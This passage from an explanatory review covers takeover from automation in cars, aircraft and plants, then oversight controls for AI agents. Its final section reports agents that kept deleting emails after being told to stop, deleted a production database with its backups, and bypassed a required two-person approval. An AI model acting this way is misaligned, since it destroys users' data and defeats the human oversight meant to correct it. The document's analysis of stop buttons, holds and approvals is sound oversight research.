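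deceleration = v² ÷ (2 × d)

| Driver starts braking after | Distance already covered | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 seconds | 97 metres | 137 metres | 4.1 m/s² |
| 4 seconds | 133 metres | 100 metres | 5.6 m/s² |
| 5 seconds | 167 metres | 67 metres | 8.3 m/s² |
| 6 seconds | 200 metres | 33 metres | 16.7 m/s² |

The first row is close to the average takeover time in a 2013 experiment by Gold and colleagues, who used this speed and time budget. A driver who reacts that fast can stop with firm braking. If she takes five seconds, she needs close to the hardest braking an ordinary car can manage on a dry road, and if she takes six, she cannot avoid hitting the lorry. She actually has slightly less time than this, because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

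Drivers also don't always brake as hard as they could. In Wang and Zhou's dangerous cases, where the gap ahead was closing rapidly, only 17% of drivers braked harder than 5 m/s² in the first three seconds after the system switched off, though many of the others may not have needed to brake that hard.

Seven seconds may therefore be long enough for most drivers to react but too short for some to understand the situation. Gold and colleagues found that drivers had low situation awareness when given this much time. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, researchers recommended giving drivers between 5 and 15 seconds, an average of 6 seconds longer than the typical takeover time. Most of the recommended time was for what happens after the driver's first action.

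### After the driver has responded

In the takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, the danger often grew after the driver took control. They measured the danger by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on that vehicle when the system switched off. In 78.5% of them, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the system switched off.

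A driver has to brake quite hard before this measure improves at all. If g is the gap and c the closing speed, time to collision rises only once her car is slowing, relative to the vehicle ahead, by more than:

c² ÷ g

Suppose she is 30 metres behind another car and closing at 10 metres per second, so she would hit it in 3 seconds. To increase that time, she must decelerate at more than 10² ÷ 30, or about 3.3 m/s², relative to that car. With gentler braking, her speed falls but her time to collision keeps shrinking.

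These figures don't mean that taking over made matters worse. Drivers often take over because a danger is growing, and it may keep growing for a second or two whoever is in control. Wang and Zhou cannot know what the systems would have done if the drivers had left them on. Many of the recordings also came from volunteers who use openpilot, driver-assistance software that people install in their own cars. These volunteers may be more attentive than most drivers.

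Steering can take much longer to settle. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues tested drivers in a simulator where the automation switched off either at regular intervals or depending on how long drivers had been looking away from the road. According to Venturer's review, drivers in both conditions needed 35 to 40 seconds to regain stable control of their lane position at 70 mph, a speed at which a car travels more than a kilometre in 35 seconds.

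Merat and colleagues also tracked eye movements and found that drivers' gaze was steadier when the switch to manual control came at predictable intervals. So was their steering after about the first ten seconds. A driver who wanders slightly within her lane for half a minute may be safe on an empty motorway, but she is less safe if the automation disengaged because of roadworks or a sharp bend.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

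If people struggle to take over because they have been doing too little, they should do worse after a failure when the system had been doing more. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance and seemed to reduce workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and had less situation awareness. The harm seemed most likely once the automation went beyond analysing information to choosing the action.

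A driver who relies on a satnav's traffic map still chooses her own route, so she can carry on if the map stops working. If the satnav always chooses for her, she may not know the other routes.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found the same trade-off at a later stage of the work, which suggests that the boundary may not be the same in every task. In its experiment, 30 participants worked with several levels of automation, which failed repeatedly. They benefited most from automation that carried out actions, as long as it worked, but recovered worse from a failure when they had not been carrying out those actions themselves.

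Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that the predicted trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure applies to professionals. They didn't find it in experiments with licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room. They argue that designers of complex plants shouldn't rely on results from simple laboratory tasks, whose participants are often students with an hour or two of practice.

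Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect of the degree of automation, but Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study had not properly tested the trade-off. A proper test would at least have to let people rely on the automation for some time and then make it fail in a way that matters. If operators have other ways of following the process, or the failure is easy to handle, a high degree of automation could look harmless.

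Both sides may be right about the situations they studied. Plant operators work in teams, train for emergencies and know the process well enough to run much of it without the automation, all of which should help them take over when it fails. The meta-analysis probably applies better to a car owner who has never practised a takeover. How far it applies to professionals is still uncertain, because few experiments have tested how they handle a serious failure after long reliance on automation.

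### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ueda and colleagues list this crash and the Three Mile Island nuclear accident among the accidents that suggest operators may be unable to retake control when automation fails.

Ice crystals first blocked the probes that measure airspeed, making the readings unreliable for a little under a minute. The autopilot and the automatic thrust control switched off. The flight computers also changed to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The captain was on his rest break, so two co-pilots had to take over, at night and at 35,000 feet.

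The pilots noticed the failure immediately. An alarm sounded for the autopilot, and one of them said that he had the controls. But they had trouble understanding the failure. The cockpit screen listed functions they had lost but showed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. They didn't apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed.

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, losing speed, and a recorded voice repeated the word "stall". Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but he mostly kept pulling it up. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot switched off. The BEA found that none of the three pilots ever formally identified the stall.

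By then the stall warning had become confusing. The computers rejected the sensor readings when the measured speed was very low, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done something wrong. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot switched off.

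Bainbridge's argument fits much of this. The autopilot normally flew the aircraft at that height, and neither co-pilot had trained to fly manually there with unreliable airspeed readings. But automation alone can't explain the crash, because other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control. The co-pilots also had far more time than a driver with a seven-second warning. Before the climb, they could probably have kept the aircraft safe by keeping its nose angle and engine power roughly the same until the readings returned.

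## Designs that help operators of vehicles, aircraft and plants take over

The pilots of flight 447 heard at once that the autopilot had switched off, but nothing in the cockpit showed why. Designers can make such warnings clearer. They can also keep the operator actively involved in the task, give her regular practice, monitor her attention, or build a machine that can keep operating safely for a while if she doesn't respond.

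### Takeover requests

A dashboard light isn't enough to signal a takeover request, because the driver may be looking at her phone. The research on takeover times suggested that drivers respond faster when the request includes sound or vibration.

In 2017, Petermeijer and colleagues compared signals that used sound, seat vibration or both with 24 people in a driving simulator, who had to steer round a stationary vehicle blocking their lane. Drivers touched the steering wheel sooner with both signals than with vibration alone, but they didn't brake or change lanes significantly sooner. Some signals came from only one side, which could have hinted at where to steer. Almost everyone overtook on the left regardless, and most people hadn't realised that the signals had a direction. A good signal may therefore get drivers to take hold of the wheel sooner without helping them decide what to do.

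An earlier request to take over gives the driver more time to decide, but a system can only warn about what it can predict or detect. It can find the end of the motorway on a map, but it may not detect a stopped lorry until the lorry is a few seconds away.

A more sensitive system would give operators some extra time but produce more false alarms. Suppose a car needs its driver once every 500 hours and issues a false takeover request once every 10 hours. Then 50 of every 51 requests are false, and a driver who has learned this may wait to see whether anything happens.

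Plant operators can also receive too many genuine alarms at once. In the 11 minutes before a 1994 explosion at a refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every two or three seconds. They could hardly have read them all, let alone worked out which mattered.

### Ten seconds to respond

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do if its driver doesn't respond. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed at up to 130 km/h. They may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The regulation doesn't cover systems such as Ford's BlueCruise, which require drivers to watch the road throughout.

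Its term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". The car has to issue one as soon as it detects a failure or an unexpected problem such as roadworks, and then goes through these stages:

| Time since the demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual signal with a sound or vibration, stops any film on its built-in screen, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Makes the warning more insistent and adds vibration or another signal the driver can feel |
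| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver still hasn't taken over, switches on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switches the system off and stays put until somebody drives it away |

The regulation calls the slowing and stopping a "minimum risk manoeuvre". At 130 km/h, a car covers about 361 metres in 10 seconds. If it starts braking only then, at 4 m/s², it needs another 163 metres and 9 seconds to stop, for a total of 524 metres and 19 seconds. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it.

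At that speed, however, the regulation requires the car's sensors to detect objects only 150 metres ahead, so the 10 seconds can't be for avoiding a lorry that has just come into view. The car itself has to brake for the lorry, and if the driver tries to switch the system off, the car may delay doing so until the danger has passed. She is therefore much safer than a driver who has seven seconds to save herself.

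The car must also check that the driver is available. It needs at least two signs of this from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. Without them, it warns her and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. In the slowest case the regulation permits, a driver who passes out could travel for about a minute, or just over two kilometres, before the car stops.

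These are minimum requirements, and meeting them shows little about how well drivers take over. A driver who blinks and moves her head may not know what is in the next lane. If she doesn't respond, the car may stop in a motorway lane, which is dangerous even with its hazard lights on. After a severe failure, the car may be unable to meet the normal requirements.

### Sharing the steering wheel

Under Regulation 157, the car drives until the driver takes over. In a shared-control system, the driver and the system steer at the same time. A motor applies a gentle force to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the system is steering and push against it.

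A simple model treats both of them as springs. If the system pulls the wheel towards angle s with stiffness k, and the driver pulls it towards angle d with stiffness h, the wheel settles at:

wheel angle = (k × s + h × d) ÷ (k + h)

Suppose the system wants to go straight on (0 degrees), while the driver wants to turn 12 degrees to avoid a pothole. If her arms are twice as stiff as the system's guidance, the wheel settles at 8 degrees. If she tenses them until they are five times as stiff, it reaches 10 degrees. A designer who doubles the strength of the guidance makes the car keep to its lane more firmly, but the same driver then gets only 6 degrees with relaxed arms. (The model leaves out the wheel's own tendency to return to the centre.)

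Mulder, Abbink and Boer tested shared control in 2012 with 42 people who drove round bends in a simulator. With shared control, the drivers reversed the steering wheel's direction 16% less often than when driving manually, and their largest deviation from the intended path was 11% smaller. Full automation reduced the largest deviation by 35%, so shared control was less precise, but it kept people steering.

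To test what happens when the guidance fails, Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) had 32 people drive with several versions and switched each off without warning near the end. Continuous guidance kept the car closest to the centre of the lane, but people steered worse for a short time after it stopped, so drivers can come to depend on the help even if they never stop steering. This did not happen with guidance that acted only after they drifted more than half a metre.

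The other weakness is that the driver and the system can apply conflicting forces even when neither is making a mistake. A driver may like to cut a bend slightly while the system pulls her back to the centre, so she has to fight the wheel all the way round. The forces also don't show her why the system is pulling, so she may not know whether it has detected a cyclist or misread a line on the road.

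### How hard the driver must pull

To take full control, a driver must exceed an override threshold, the force at which the system gives up control. Two air crashes show what can go wrong when such a threshold is very low or very high.

In 1972, the captain of an Eastern Air Lines jet probably bumped his control column, which was enough to switch off the autopilot's altitude hold. The crew were busy with a faulty indicator light and didn't notice the descent in time to avoid crashing in the Florida Everglades. In 1994, the co-pilot of a China Airlines Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan, accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. He pushed forward on the column to continue the descent, but in that mode pushing didn't disconnect the autopilot, which kept adjusting the tail to raise the nose. The aircraft went badly out of balance and stalled, and 264 people died.

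Regulation 157 requires the threshold for taking over by steering to combine a force with a duration, so a brief knock to the wheel shouldn't count. The threshold must also depend partly on whether the driver is attentive. For instance, a manufacturer could require a firmer pull from a driver who is looking at the back seat.

If the driver brakes harder than the automated system, the car follows the driver's braking. But if the driver's hands are off the wheel, the system keeps steering and asks the driver to take over, because otherwise nobody would be steering.

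An override that always takes effect can also be dangerous. Condon (2026) reports in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* that a Tesla went through the wall of a house in Katy, Texas, at highway speed in June 2026 and killed a woman inside. The driver had said the self-driving software was on, but federal investigators found that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Regulation 157 doesn't apply to that car, but it lets a system reduce or ignore an input that would cause an imminent collision. Such a rule can protect a driver who presses the wrong pedal, if the system correctly predicts the collision.

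### Switching off or carrying on

When a driver steers slightly to the left to keep away from a lorry, some systems switch off, while others let her choose her position within the lane and continue to help.

*Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the insurers' research group IIHS, describes a survey of 1,260 owners of partially automated cars. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on after the driver made a small steering correction, while Tesla's and General Motors' stopped centring the car. Owners watched a video in which they were about to pass a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Those whose systems stayed on were 40% less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup was weaving.

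Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, thinks repeatedly having to switch a system back on may discourage people from steering. The comparison is fairly balanced, because each pair of makers included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel. But owners had chosen their own cars, and the study recorded only what they said they would do. Most owners also believed their system stayed on, including those whose system didn't, so any effect probably comes more from habit than knowledge.

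BMWBLOG's *The BMW iX3 Beat Tesla And Volvo In A Seven-Car Driver Assistance* (2026), on an enthusiasts' site, reports a test by the British magazine Auto Express. The Tesla Model Y's system disengaged 11 times when drivers made inputs, whereas the winning BMW blended drivers' inputs with its own steering. The Tesla still scored 16 out of 20 for assisted driving, against the BMW's 18. Automotive World's *Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems* reports that Euro NCAP, Europe's car-testing body, also considers whether a driver can steer round a pothole without the system resisting.

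A system that resumes by itself can leave the driver unsure whether it is steering. The General Motors system resumed only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, sometimes with a delay. If the driver let go too soon, neither the driver nor the system would be keeping the car in its lane.

### Giving parts of the task back

Adaptive automation moves whole tasks between the operator and the machine, so it can work in plants and aircraft, where the two may have no steering wheel to share. For example, it can return a task to an operator who has had little to do or has started to miss things.

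Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in 1996 with a task like the one in the earlier gauge experiments. As before, people at first missed most of the program's failures. In two groups, people then watched the gauges themselves for 10 minutes before the program took over again, though in one of these groups only those who had been performing badly did so. Both groups afterwards caught significantly more of the program's failures than people whose program had run throughout.

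Kaber and Endsley (2004) obtained less encouraging results when they varied the level of automation and the length of each automated period. Participants dealt with targets on a screen and also watched a gauge. Intermediate levels of automation improved their situation awareness but didn't improve their performance or reduce their workload. They watched the gauge better when the main task was automated for more of the time, because they had more attention to spare. Returning a task to people can therefore help them supervise that task but leave them less able to supervise everything else.

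Each time a program returns a task to the operator, she has to take it over. It may hand back control of the fuel pumps because she seems idle, just as she starts to deal with a leak. She also has to know at every moment which tasks are hers.

Pilots can practise on a schedule instead. In 2010, Ebbatson and colleagues found that airline pilots who had recently flown more by hand controlled a simulated aircraft better, though the better pilots may have chosen to fly by hand more often. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) considered the loss of skill serious enough to encourage manual flying. Pilots also need to practise failures in a simulator, because hand-flying on a clear day wouldn't have prepared the crew of flight 447 for unreliable airspeed readings.

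### Monitoring the driver

Older driver-monitoring systems check for hands on the wheel. Newer ones use a camera to follow the driver's head and eyes, and warn her when she looks away for too long.

Warnings change how drivers behave. For a month, IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* followed 14 people who were new to Tesla's Autopilot. Reminders that grew more insistent and used several kinds of signal were very effective. But the longer people used the system, the sooner they took their hands off the wheel again once a reminder stopped, because they had learned what the system required.

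The two fatal BlueCruise crashes of 2024 show a more serious limit. *Ford BlueCruise Safety Issues 'Contributed' to Fatal Crashes* reports that the driver in San Antonio received two alerts to watch the road in the half-minute before the crash. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered away in either crash. Skores (2026) reports in *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* that the monitoring had missed glances away from the road. The driver in Philadelphia was also drunk, so she might not have been able to take over even if a warning had made her look up. Ford replied that investigators had found no defects in the system.

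Recent tests have found large differences in how well cars monitor and warn drivers. In the Auto Express test, the BMW earned all 21 points for driver monitoring and speed warnings, while the Leapmotor B10 earned only 2. A pair of glasses fooled the monitor in a Volkswagen, and the Jaecoo 7 gave false warnings about distraction. ecomento's *Euro-NCAP-Crashtest* (2026) reports that Euro NCAP praised the Kia EV2 for adjusting its warnings and interventions to how attentive the driver is. This should allow a car to warn a distracted driver early without bothering an attentive one. These tests rate the equipment and don't measure whether drivers take over any better.

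False warnings matter because people can switch off many monitors. According to *Nieuwe regels maken auto’s in 2026 nog vervelender*, a critical article on the Belgian site auto55.be, every new car sold in the EU has needed advanced driver monitoring since July 2026. Drivers may turn it off, but it has to come back on each time they start the car. An ordinary glance over the shoulder can trigger a warning, according to the article.

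Many drivers seem to accept being monitored, though. In an IIHS survey of nearly 3,500 Subaru owners, 87% kept their camera system on for most or all drives, and 63% of those who used it thought it helped them avoid distractions (Claims Journal, 2025). IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that vibration could be less annoying than sound, based on separate work on lane warnings.

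None of this shows that monitoring makes partly automated cars safer than ordinary ones. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, an IIHS vice president says the institute sees no safety benefit from adaptive cruise control and lane centring, and that people are more likely to be distracted while using them. Monitoring may therefore mainly offset a risk that the automation creates.

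### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX could override MCAS, an automated flight-control function, but trained crews still lost control of two aircraft. MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It did so by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. A faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

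Boeing expected pilots to treat an MCAS malfunction as "runaway" stabiliser trim, a failure they already knew. They would flip two cut-out switches to disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel beside their seats. But they first had to recognise the failure. A runaway stabiliser keeps moving, but MCAS moved it for up to about ten seconds, stopped and later started again.

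The faulty sensor also set off other alarms. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *NTSB cites competing pilot warnings and flawed safety assumptions* (2019) describes alarms that "shook, clacked and lit up throughout the cockpit" of the Ethiopian aircraft. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) criticises Boeing's simulator tests for reproducing the stabiliser's movement but not these other alarms. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Congressional investigators later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds.

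Pilots could interrupt MCAS with a thumb switch that moved the stabiliser back electrically. But if the sensor still gave a high reading, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switch. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before he handed the controls to his co-pilot, who made shorter corrections and lost control of the aircraft. Automatic resumption is convenient when a system is working properly, but here it meant the pilots had to correct for the same fault repeatedly.

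On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column, the most natural reaction to a falling nose, also stopped the stabiliser from automatically pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this feature for MCAS, which had to work while a pilot was pulling back.

On earlier 737s, one cut-out switch disconnected only the automatic trim and left the thumb switches working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so pilots who shut out MCAS also lost the motor they needed to reverse its trim changes. They could correct the trim with the thumb switches before cutting off the power, but they had to know to do it in that order.

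By the time of the second crash, Boeing had told airlines about the runaway procedure, and the Ethiopian crew used the cut-out switches. But the stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the engines were close to take-off power. The force of the air on the tail grows with the square of the speed, so flying 40% faster roughly doubles it. The co-pilot tried the manual wheel and said it wasn't working. Flight data suggest that the crew then switched the electric power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more before the crash.

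The override worked in better circumstances the day before the Lion Air crash. Another crew, with a third pilot in the cockpit, had the same fault on the same aircraft. They used the cut-out switches and flew on to Jakarta by hand.

Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and can't move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The FAA required simulator training before pilots could fly the aircraft again. Pilots who use the cut-out switches still have to turn the trim wheel by hand, but MCAS should no longer make it so hard to turn.

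## Controls for stopping, redirecting and undoing AI agents

The Ethiopian Airlines pilots could switch off the automation but couldn't easily undo what it had already done. People who use AI agents can have the same problem. An agent may carry out dozens of steps on someone's files, email or accounts after a single instruction, and by the time that person notices a mistake, it may be impossible to undo.

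Unlike a moving car or aircraft, an AI agent can usually pause without danger. A program that sorts invoices can halt for an hour, for example, so designers can build in delays that would be impossible in a car travelling at 130 km/h.

### What users could not do

Wang and colleagues studied 695 incidents and identified 12 ways that interaction between people and agents fails. Four of them concern a person's ability to limit, stop or reverse what an agent does.

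| Failure | What people could not do | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | Easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| No timely intervention | Stop a visible failure before it took effect | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Regain control by trying to stop or override the agent or reach a human | 42 | 25 | 17 |
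| No effective repair | Undo the action, correct the result or obtain redress | 42 | 22 | 20 |

"Low autonomy" means the user took part in everything the system did, as in a chat. "High autonomy" means the agent led the work while the user delegated, approved or watched. One incident can appear in several rows.

A director of alignment at Meta watched an agent built on the open-source program OpenClaw start deleting her Gmail inbox. She repeatedly told it to stop from her phone, but it continued. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and by then the agent had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

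In another incident, a coding agent in the programming tool Cursor was doing a routine job in a test environment for the company PocketOS. It used an access token that the company had issued for managing web domains but that also allowed destructive changes to the live system. The agent deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups in about nine seconds. Hardly anyone could have reacted fast enough to save the database, even with the better stop button that would have saved the emails.

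Wang and colleagues warn that their counts don't measure how common these failures are. Public records may over-represent severe outcomes and consumer products, and they rarely include failures that a company caught internally. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230.

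They also draw no conclusions from differences between the counts. Almost all the late interventions were in high-autonomy incidents, which would make sense if agents do more between human checks. But most of the high-autonomy incidents are recent, so newer products or changes in what journalists report could also have affected the pattern.

### How many actions get through

An invented example shows why timing matters so much. An agent deletes 2 files a second. The user notices after 15 seconds, and the agent stops 5 seconds later. The number of files deleted is:

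deletions = rate × (time to notice + time to stop) = 2 × (15 + 5) = 40

Making the agent stop within 1 second instead of 5 would still let 32 deletions through, because most of the delay comes from noticing.

A hold, which delays each deletion before it becomes final, works better here. With a hold of at least 20 seconds, the user can cancel all 40 deletions. With a hold of 10 seconds, the first 20 are already final when the agent stops, so she can cancel only the other 20. Stopping the agent must also pause the countdown, or the earliest deletions will become final while she is still looking for the cancel button.

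A one-day hold on deleting databases would have given PocketOS time to recover, even though the agent needed only seconds to act. Holds have drawbacks, such as the storage needed for files awaiting deletion. They also don't work for actions that must take effect immediately, such as buying a share at the current price.

### From suggestions to actions

Long before today's agents, designers were working on when a program should act, ask or leave the user alone. Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft, addressed this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), using the example of a program that read emails and offered to schedule meetings. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the program can take the next step.

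Horvitz compared the expected value of acting with that of doing nothing, and the program could also ask the user. In simplified form, if p is the probability that the user wants the action, B is the benefit when she does and C is the cost when she doesn't, acting beats doing nothing when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

A good undo function lets a program act with less certainty because less time is lost when it guesses wrong. Suppose a correct calendar entry saves the user 1 minute and a wrong one takes 3 minutes to find and remove. The program should then act only if it is more than 75% sure. If a wrong action instead destroys work that takes 100 minutes to redo, the program needs to be about 99% sure.

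*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a 2019 paper by Saleema Amershi and colleagues, presents 18 guidelines, including making a system easy to dismiss and correct. It groups them by when they apply: initially, during interaction, when the system is wrong, and over time.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, argue that both works mainly addressed limited tasks such as search and recommendations, and don't fully cover long-term shared control between people and agents or recovery from complex failures. Unlike dismissing a film recommendation, dismissing an agent may leave the user with 40 missing files. Zhu and colleagues propose 14 principles of their own, including that users should always have an explicit way to override an agent or adjust how much it does unprompted.

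### Editable plans

An agent is easiest to redirect before it starts. Many agents list their planned steps, and some let the user change the list.

In *Cocoa*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built a system that lets scientific researchers share work with an AI agent. The agent proposes a plan inside the researcher's document. The researcher can edit its steps, add new ones and assign each step to herself or to the agent. She can also correct a step's result before the agent uses it in the next step, for instance by adding papers the agent didn't find. The plan stays editable throughout because people often learn what they need only after seeing the first results.

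In a laboratory study, 16 researchers could steer Cocoa, an AI agent with editable plans, better than a chat-based agent and found it as easy to use. Another seven researchers used it in their own work for a week and valued being able to divide the steps between themselves and the agent. Both studies were small and involved searching and reading scientific papers, where a wrong step rarely destroys anything. They show that editable plans help people get what they want, but they didn't test whether such plans prevent damage.

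Software developers do similar things without a special interface. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who configure an agent to avoid specific mistakes before giving it any instructions. They then revise its plan with it and suggest solutions before it begins.

Letting users edit an agent's plan gives them control only if the software enforces the edits. Otherwise, the agent may still carry out a deleted step, just as it may do something the user prohibited in a prompt.

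Plans also leave out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in a low-level argument, meaning a value passed to a command, such as the name of the folder to delete. A user could reasonably approve the step "Clear the test data" and have no way to tell from the plan that the command targets the live database.

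### Approval steps

An agent can ask for approval just before it acts so that the user can catch errors of this kind. Asking about every action soon leads to approval fatigue, so the system needs a way to decide which actions need approval.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a research system from Microsoft that sorts actions by whether they can be reversed. Its developers label each type of action in advance:

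- Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the system asks the user.
- Scrolling a page is "never irreversible", so the system goes ahead.
- Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", so a separate AI model decides whether to ask.

The middle category is the difficult one because one click may open a menu and the next may send a payment. If the AI model misjudges the second click, the user never gets the chance to approve the payment. The labels also cover only whether an action can be reversed, but a person might want to approve some reversible actions, such as changing the price of everything in an online shop for an hour.

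Designers also have to decide how often to ask. Suppose an agent carries out 40 steps of one minute each and makes an error in 1% of them. A check takes the user 30 seconds and always finds an error, and the agent then repeats the work from that step onward. Ignoring further errors in the repeated work, the average extra time is:

| When the user checks | Time spent checking | Average time repeating work | Total |
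|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 20 minutes | 0.4 minutes | 20.4 minutes |
| After every 10 steps | 2 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 4.1 minutes |
| Only at the end | 0.5 minutes | 7.2 minutes | 7.7 minutes |

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a more detailed model of this trade-off, based on how eight people found and repaired an agent's errors. In a test of the model, 48 participants supervised agents and fixed their mistakes. They finished 13.54% sooner with checks at the points set by the model than when they could check only at the end, and 81% preferred the intermediate checks.

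A model that minimises time assumes that the only consequence of an error is repeated work. If step 17 sends an email to a thousand customers, the user should check before that step, even if no check is scheduled there.

An agent can also pause when it is unsure. *DoubleAgents* (2025) tested this with 10 people who used an agent to coordinate work with others. They became more comfortable handing over routine tasks because they knew the agent would pause when it was unsure. Like the forecasters who could adjust an algorithm by two percentiles, they delegated more once they had a way to step in. But the pause works only if the agent can detect its own uncertainty, and agents often make mistakes without signaling any.

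People may also miss the mistake when they are asked to check. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 71 cases in which a person supervised a coding task with a defect that wasn't obvious, such as refund rules that didn't match the requirements. In 65 of them, the person did more than the one check required before accepting the code. Yet people recognised the defect in only 30 cases and fixed it in 26. The share they fixed rose from 9 of 36 in the first round to 17 of 35 in the second.

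These people were clearly not just clicking "approve", so carelessness can't explain all their failures. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), an approver has to keep track of the agent's goals, plan, current state and past actions, and existing interfaces do little to help. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds that the approver needs an independent basis for judgement. For example, if an agent reports that all the tests passed, the user should be able to see the test results.

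Agents can also bypass approval steps. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited the access rights of the engineer who had assigned it a bug, which let it make changes to live systems without the required approval from two people. It deleted and rebuilt an environment, which took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours.

### Pausing and stopping

Plans and approvals depend on somebody predicting where trouble will occur. For everything else, the user needs to be able to interrupt.

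Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents use two commercial ones, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Participants planned a holiday, made slides or decided how to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most managed these deliberately simple tasks, and they rated the agents highly. On a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, Operator averaged 88.8 for holiday planning and 69.8 for slides, while Manus averaged 78.0 for holiday planning and 90.6 for slides.

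Several participants wanted finer control. One said, "I'd like a pause button if it's going off the rails." Some hesitated to message the AI agent, Manus, while it was working, even though it invited them to, because they feared it would lose its progress. Others thought starting again would be quicker than having the agent correct its work. One participant noticed that removing a block of text seemed to take longer than creating seven slides.

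People also have to realise that something is wrong. In Shome and colleagues' study, 14 of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message, and some people didn't notice or blamed their own computer. High usability scores therefore don't show that people could recover from a failure.

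Showing more of the agent's work doesn't necessarily solve this. The developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed could use an agent's displayed reasoning to supervise it only when they could keep up with that reasoning and understand it.

Designers must decide what happens to the action in progress when the user presses stop. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 22 agent systems, raises this as an open design problem. An agent that stops at once may leave a folder half moved or a payment sent but not recorded. Letting it finish the current step makes this less likely, but that step may be what the user is trying to prevent, such as deleting old emails.

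Databases group changes into a transaction that either takes effect completely or not at all, so the user can stop at any moment without leaving a half-finished change. An agent that works across several websites usually can't group its changes this way, because no single system controls all of them.

The stop command must also work independently of the model. In the inbox case, the user typed her commands to the agent that was deleting her emails, and it kept going until she ended the process on her computer. Wang and colleagues found that people who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction. When a German man's Alexa speaker started playing music at full volume at 2 am, he couldn't stop it from his phone, and the police eventually entered his flat and unplugged it.

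Stopping an automated system doesn't halt the actions it has already set in motion. An Australian telecoms company's program kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the program wouldn't have brought back the technicians already on the road.

### Taking over the screen

Sometimes the user wants to do a step herself. Operator and Manus let her take control of the browser or computer the agent is using, then hand it back. In Cocoa, she can take over a single step of the plan.

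A user taking over from an AI agent usually has more time than a driver taking over from an automated car, but she still has to understand what the agent has done so far. In a study by Shome and colleagues, some participants were surprised that the agent was making slides by writing code, and one of them felt left out of the process. Someone who has only used slide software can't take over a half-written program.

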